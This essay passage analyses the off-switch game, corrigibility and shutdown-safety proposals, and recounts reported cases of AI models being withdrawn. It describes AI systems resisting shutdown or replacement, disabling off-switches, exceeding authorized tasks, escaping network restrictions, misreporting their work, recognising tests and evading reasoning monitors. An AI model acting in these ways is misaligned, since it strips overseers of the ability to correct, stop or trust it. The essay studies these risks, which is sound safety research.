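Watching the AI for longer doesn't help the observer choose between the explanations. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and even then the explanations fit equally well.

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the fixed routine contains little else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the aim and the planner also adds very little to the program. The explanation that an AI competently helps people is therefore about as simple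 as the explanation that it hates them but is perfectly incompetent at harming them.

The result depends on the programming language, because somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express basic steps, such as reversing a sign, in a short program.

They wrote about machines that try to learn what humans want, but the proof works equally well for humans trying to learn what a machine wants. One of their further arguments may not apply, because they think the true explanation of human behaviour is complicated, partly because human biases are, whereas an AI might have a simple goal and few biases. Even so, if the AI's goal and planner are both simple, reversing both gives another simple explanation of its behaviour.

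### Evidence that could separate the explanations

People often agree about each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. For example, when a carpenter hits his thumb and swears, everyone assumes that he was aiming at the nail. Nobody knows which assumptions would be right for an AI, and they vary even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

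Looking inside the agent can help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in the hand, which she would do either if she wanted his money and trusted the odds, or if she wanted to charm him by letting him win and took his confidence as a sign that he had those cards.

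How she decides whether to stay in would show what she wants. She wants the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above half, but she wants Bob to win if she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in when it is below half.

Engineers could look for the same difference in the wasteful AI. It has a false belief if the digits raise its estimate of how well people are doing, but it wants the digits for their own sake if they raise its score directly. The engineers must also know what the parts of the program represent, because a quantity labelled "human welfare" might include the welfare of computers.

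People could look outside the program, at the records of how they built and trained the AI. They could also show the AI evidence that the digits help nobody. An AI that was merely mistaken should then stop, while one that wanted the digits would carry on. This test relies on more than what people can observe, because it assumes that the AI responds sensibly to evidence and isn't pretending.

They could also ask what the activity will achieve and by when. If the AI promises a new medicine within five years and none appears, its explanation becomes less credible. This test wouldn't work for an AI waiting for the universe to cool, because everyone would die long before the promised date.

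### The off-switch game

People who correctly conclude that the activity is useless can stop it only if the AI lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when it would. A robot has a plan and wants only what is best for a human, but it isn't sure how much the human would value the plan, compared with a value of 0 for the robot being off. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

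Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 6, because the human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience.

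Now suppose people misjudge the plan at a rate e, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 if e is below 0.4, so the robot will defer to people who are wrong a third of the time, but not half the time.

A more confident robot demands much better judges:

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers if e is below |
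|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if people are less likely to be wrong than it is.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same reasoning, a robot trying to serve an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from them.

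Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved more general results. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For imperfect people, they consider a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is then

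σ²r − |μ|c,

where r measures how much more readily people allow better plans, and c is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes σ larger and favours deferring. If people press the switch at random, r is 0 and the robot has no more reason to accept their decision than to accept a lightning strike.

Harmless waste is a difficult case for this model. Suppose continuing is still worth +10 if the activity is useful, but only −1 if it is pointless. A robot that is 60% sure the activity is useful will then defer only if people are wrong less than about 6% of the time, compared with 40% before. The robot gains less from letting people stop it because it loses little by continuing a pointless activity.

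People may also judge such cases less reliably. In one version of the game, they make more mistakes when less is at stake. At one setting, they misjudge a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45% of the time. They would usually recognize that a plan to poison the oceans is bad, but might be almost guessing about a calculation that does little harm.

### How the same fault can protect itself

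The fault that makes an AI waste its resources can also make it almost certain that people are wrong to shut it down. Suppose people are wrong 20% of the time about whether to shut it down. An AI that is 60% sure of its plan will lower its confidence to about 27% when they try to shut it down. An AI that starts 99% sure will still be about 96% sure, because it will put the attempt down to human error.

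Several of the faulty AIs described earlier would be this confident. An AI with a prior that keeps it from experimenting expects disaster if it abandons its routine, and being switched off would interrupt that routine. An AI that thinks it lives in a simulation expects simulated people to protest. Both may be trying to help, but they learn little from what people do.

The AI that bets on one chance in a trillion learns nothing from people's objections either, because it already agrees that its search will almost certainly fail.

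The game doesn't apply to an AI whose goals include computing digits of pi, because the robot in the game wants only what the human wants. Such an AI might defer to doctors about how to run a hospital and still refuse to give up the computers it uses for pi.

By taking a majority vote, people could make their judgement more convincing to an AI that is merely overconfident. If 13 people each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. An AI that is 99% sure it is right would then have reason to defer, provided it believes the errors are independent.

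Designers could instead make the AI less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little confidence will be ineffective because it can't tell which of its possible plans is worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of plans, so a friendly AI with millions of uses for its factories might let people stop it at any time and still achieve very little.

### When the AI can learn without deferring

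The robot in the game can learn what the human wants only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study people, and then decide for itself. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, because the AI has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, but doesn't know which. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI now knows that blue paperclips are wrong, but can't tell which of the other two is right. Letting people switch it off seems sensible, since they will go on to pursue what they really want. But by its own standard, it does better to refuse, find out whether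 they prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those.

In the numerical example, suppose the AI could disable the switch and then misread people's wishes only 2% of the time. Doing so would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.02 = 5.8, whereas deferring is worth only 5 if people misjudge plans 10% of the time. An AI that misreads people's wishes less often than they misjudge its plans would therefore disable the switch and study people rather than defer to them.

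The essay reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game. Russell objected that the AI with the paperclips gives zero probability to everything people want, which no sensible designer would allow. He added that if the AI's best available theory were close enough to the truth for people to get 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably do far better with the AI than without it. He also saw no reason to worry about an AI that wouldn't switch off if it only wanted to keep observing and this was guaranteed to be harmless.

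Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects any rule people now know how to write to lead the AI to values far from human ones. He added that even a rule that led to the right values would not make the AI accept correction, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

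The essay concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof gives some support to Yudkowsky's concern. People's behaviour is consistent with any aim, so even unlimited observation can't correct an AI that starts with bad assumptions about how people make decisions. But the proof doesn't show that designers will choose bad assumptions.

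A small error by the designers could make an AI both waste its resources and resist shutdown. Suppose they give the AI many theories about how much people value digits of pi, but forget to include the theory that the digits are worthless. Under every remaining theory, the calculation does some good, so if people press the off-switch, the AI can only conclude that they have made a mistake. It would see deferring to them as no better than acting if they are perfectly rational, and worse if they ever err.

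If the designers include the correct theory and the AI can learn that it is true, the AI will eventually stop by itself, so the off-switch is most useful while the AI is still learning. If the correct theory is missing, people will always need the switch, but the AI's uncertainty won't make it accept the switch.

The game also assumes that the AI will accept free information. An agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects free information to make it worse off, because it can ignore what it learns. An agent that has a different attitude to risk, or that expects to misread people's reactions, might refuse the information and disable its switch even if it was very unsure about its plan.

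### Making the switch independent of the goal

If good aims don't guarantee that an AI will accept correction, designers could try to secure corrigibility separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible AI should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the AI changes.

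*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, describes the desired AI as having one goal until somebody presses its shutdown button and another afterwards. This is hard to achieve because an AI pursuing the first goal may have good reason to keep people away from the button.

Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the AI's utility function so that it wouldn't care whether it carried on or was shut down. If carrying on is worth 10 to the AI, for example, the adjusted function also assigns 10 to a shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best result was an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an AI has no reason to fight for control of the switch or to keep it working, so it might dismantle the switch if it needed the copper.

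The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed making an AI indifferent to how long it runs. The AI would still prefer better results to worse ones, but only when comparing futures of the same length. It wouldn't sacrifice anything to run for ten years instead of two, so it would have less reason to resist shutdown. In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way on small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between game lengths, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

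Thorstad objects that this design has a high "safety tax", meaning that it gives up performance for safety. Suppose an AI can do work worth 1 in two days or work worth 100 in five days. If it chooses each length half the time, its average is 50.5, although it could always have achieved 100. Yet it gets a perfect score for "usefulness" as Cullen and colleagues define it:

0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 100/100 = 1.

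They acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. If an AI were equally likely to choose each of 100 possible running times, and only the longest gave it time to do anything important, it would achieve little more than 1% of what it could. A design intended to make shutdown easy could therefore cause almost as much waste as in the 1% case.

Whether to accept this drawback depends partly on what the AI does. A short-lived research assistant that doesn't care about the future may still be very useful, but an AI that protects the world from epidemics needs to prepare for threats that are years away.

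### How likely resistance is

Such sacrifices are worthwhile only if AIs would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that the standard arguments haven't shown it is hard to build competent AIs that accept shutdown when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe.

The best-known argument that most AIs will try to stay on is that doing so helps them achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that shutting down may serve some of them better. An existential catastrophe would also prevent the AI from achieving many of its goals. The argument therefore depends on further assumptions about which goals the AI has and how much weight it gives them.

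In a more formal argument, Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to prefer what happens if its button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad points out that the model leaves out human requests. If people urgently ask an AI to shut down, it has new evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and it may also care about honouring the request. Thorstad compares the AI to his dog, who drops what he finds in the street when asked, even though he would like to eat it.

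Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered AIs in situations unlike any in their training. They assumed that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have made it behave well in training. For every such goal that favours shutdown, there are others that favour reaching some state the AI can keep returning to. If there are many such states and the AI cares enough about the future, it will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely, because present AIs apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

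In tests, some language models have avoided shutdown in order to finish a task, though clearer instructions often reduced or removed the behaviour.

Thorstad's objections are convincing against the claim that almost any capable AI would resist shutdown, but less reassuring about the 1% case. He says defenders of Thornley's argument would have to assume that the AI is badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them. An ineffective friendly AI may well be badly confused, since confusion could be what made it ineffective.

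The AI could also resist because it cares about people. If it believes that shutdown would bring back wars and epidemics, it might conclude that obeying even a sincere request would kill the people who made it. The request might also not be unanimous, because people who disagree about the value of the present outcome have different thresholds for shutting the AI down. If some people wanted it to stop and others wanted it to continue, the AI couldn't respect everyone's wishes.

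His reply works better if people can explain exactly what is wrong, such as a mistake about thermodynamics in the AI's calculation, because a friendly AI can check that. If they say only that they don't see the point of the activity, the AI learns only that they don't understand it, which it may already know.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers the opposite approach, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Other researchers had also explored this idea. The AI's secondary goal would be to do useful work. An AI too weak to reach its off-switch would do the work, and an AI strong enough to be dangerous would turn itself off.

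In his design, the AI runs inside two nested "sandboxes", or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and the AI can reach an off-switch as soon as it escapes. The designers try to make every dangerous ability provide a way out of the inner sandbox. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a website that shuts down the AI as soon as it visits. If they are worried about manipulation, they can add puzzles that require the same understanding of other minds but are easier than manipulating a person.

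Conitzer outlines a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and each ability must have a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. They must test an AI at that intermediate level before building a stronger one. The AI must then immediately switch itself off, and people must stop building more powerful AIs. Conitzer admits that they might instead strengthen the sandbox to get more work out of the AI.

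The method could also cause waste. Conitzer notes that the AI might spend all its time looking for a way to shut itself down. He thinks designers could avoid this by making it best for the AI to give up after a short while. For example, an AI that values shutdown at 1,000 points and an hour of useful work at 1 point will keep trying as long as the next hour has more than a 0.1% chance of success. If that chance starts at 10% and halves every hour, the AI will give up after seven hours and start working.

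But that works only if useful work can outweigh a small chance of shutdown. If shutdown always takes priority, the AI will choose even a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the switch over curing a disease. It will keep searching as long as it thinks there is any chance, like the AI that never stops counting its paperclips.

People might also shut down an AI because it behaves badly, which gives an AI whose goal is to be shut down a reason to behave badly. It could fill its computers with digits of pi to make somebody lose patience and press the switch. The calculation would then serve the AI's purpose well, and shutting it down would achieve its goal.

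Conitzer also describes an AI that fails for years to shut itself down, then one day succeeds, after people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. He suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve, and going back to an earlier AI if necessary. But a change in the world, such as a widely reported discovery, might have allowed the AI to shut itself down, and earlier AIs could then use it too.

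## Observed cases: AI systems withdrawn, restored and replaced

AI companies have already withdrawn systems that many people found useful, and since 2025 several of these decisions have been public enough to study. These were chatbots and software agents, not systems running most of the world's factories, but the people in charge faced a small version of the choice in the 1% case. Their system did some good but had a fault, and they couldn't be sure the next one would be better.

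### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

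The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The flattery was a mild form of the failure Yudkowsky warned about in AIs rewarded for approval.

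Tests before the launch missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' judgement and released the update. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision. People living under a wasteful AI might be as content as those users, and the few who had doubts might also be unable to say exactly what was wrong.

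OpenAI lost little by going back. It gave up whatever the update had improved, which may have included better memory and more recent information, and restored a version that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as having "more balanced behavior". People had been using that version until the week before, so its behavior was already known. The people in the 1% case have no earlier version to restore, and the world before their AI had wars and epidemics.

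### A replacement that users rejected

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. Within days, the company restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

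The April episode gives some reason to doubt that the users were right, since people had also liked the flattering update. But OpenAI didn't have to settle the question, because it could run both models and let each subscriber choose the one they preferred. People who disagree about the value of a singleton don't have this option, because they all have to live with the same decision about whether it runs the world.

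### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Sometimes a government order leads a developer to withdraw an AI system. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for use in defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

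The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

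The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Secretary explained that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

To repair the system, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic found that it stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

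The repair made the model slightly less useful. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The suspension deprived the public of a model it had used for three days. The partners' loss was more serious because they had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout.

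The shutdown was a mistake of the kind the unilateralist's curse makes likely if Anthropic was right about the evidence, but it removed a real risk if the government was right. Either way, the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and was reversible, whereas a wrong decision to switch off an AI that prevents wars could kill millions of people before anyone corrected it.

### A model that was less lazy and less obedient

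In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. To make Astra harder to misuse for cyberattacks, OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and improved how its safeguards take several conversations into account.

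In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident prompted OpenAI to build a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. This result and the 0% result may both be correct, because the tests set different tasks. But anyone who had seen only the 0% result would have been far too confident.

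OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorized without checking with them.

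Mint reports that OpenAI had also reduced the model's tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, and had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. This case comes closest to repairing an ineffective friendly AI, since a model that gives up too easily wastes much of its ability. Engineers who want the wasteful AI to use its other 99% would also have to worry that a model that never gives up may ignore the limits people set.

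More persistent models aren't always more disobedient, though. Just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was cheaper, more capable and better behaved than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol's failure rate on a safety test for operating a computer was 4.3%, compared with 17.4% for the earlier model. Sol still tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, down from 64.4%.

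Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra deprived customers of a more capable model, but nobody depended on it yet. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra or switch to Sol, and OpenAI could still decide to release the new model later. Withdrawing a system is much harder once people have built their work around it.

### Testing the next version

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In a separate incident on 20 September, a different model, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work with its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after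 cutting off the models' internet access.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had given inaccurate reporting as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the replacement still had some of the same problem.

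GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores are a sign that safety is getting worse. The scores alone can't confirm this, but the concern is reasonable, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. People choosing a successor to a singleton would need to use tests to estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, but the successor would be far more capable than Astra and might be far better at recognizing tests.

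### Saved copies

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it still had the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Engineers can run the same model again if they have its weights and suitable software. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did this partly because, in tests, some Claude models had tried to avoid being replaced, and it hoped they would have less reason to do so if retirement were less final.

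Anthropic's promise guarantees only that it could bring a retired model back, not that anyone will be able to use it. That is nearly all a chatbot needs to resume work within hours, because the computers, website and customers are still there. A restored singleton would also have to regain control of everything it used to run.

A bad decision can also become permanent if copies of an AI are outside its builders' control. In 2025, Altman delayed a model that OpenAI planned to let anyone download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him explaining that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back." OpenAI can withdraw a faulty version of ChatGPT because the model runs on computers it controls. If a successor to the wasteful AI copied itself onto computers elsewhere, its builders could no longer withdraw it, even if they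 had saved the old one.

### What a singleton would lack

Nobody in these cases had to do without AI while the developers worked on the problem:

| System withdrawn | What people could use instead | Time until its return or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | The previous version | About 24 hours for the full rollback |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | A few days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Older Claude models and rival companies' models | About 18 days |
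| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | About seven weeks |

A singleton has no rivals that could take over its work for seven weeks. Its builders might still have the code of an earlier version, but that version would have no experience of keeping the peace or running the hospitals. They could reduce this problem by keeping separate, weaker systems in daily use, if the singleton allowed it.

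The developers could also turn these models off, and no model had a say in its withdrawal or the power to prevent it. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 on the evening the order arrived because its staff controlled the service. If the wasteful AI ran the computers and the power stations, people would need its cooperation to shut it down. They might also depend on it for the laboratories where they tested its successor and the networks they used to discuss the results.

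Rivals make it easier for customers to do without a model, but they also make it harder for a developer to withdraw one. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios. The builders of a singleton that held off other AIs would be better off than these companies in this respect, because they would not face that pressure until they shut it down.

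These cases are almost no help in estimating how likely a singleton's successor would be to succeed or fail. Companies rarely publish an explanation of an update that worked, so the known cases overrepresent bad ones. The failures were also small compared with extinction or a near miss. OpenAI discovered how bad its April 2025 update was by releasing it and watching what happened for two days, then rolled it back. The successor's builders would have to find such a fault before release, using tests like the ones that missed it at OpenAI.
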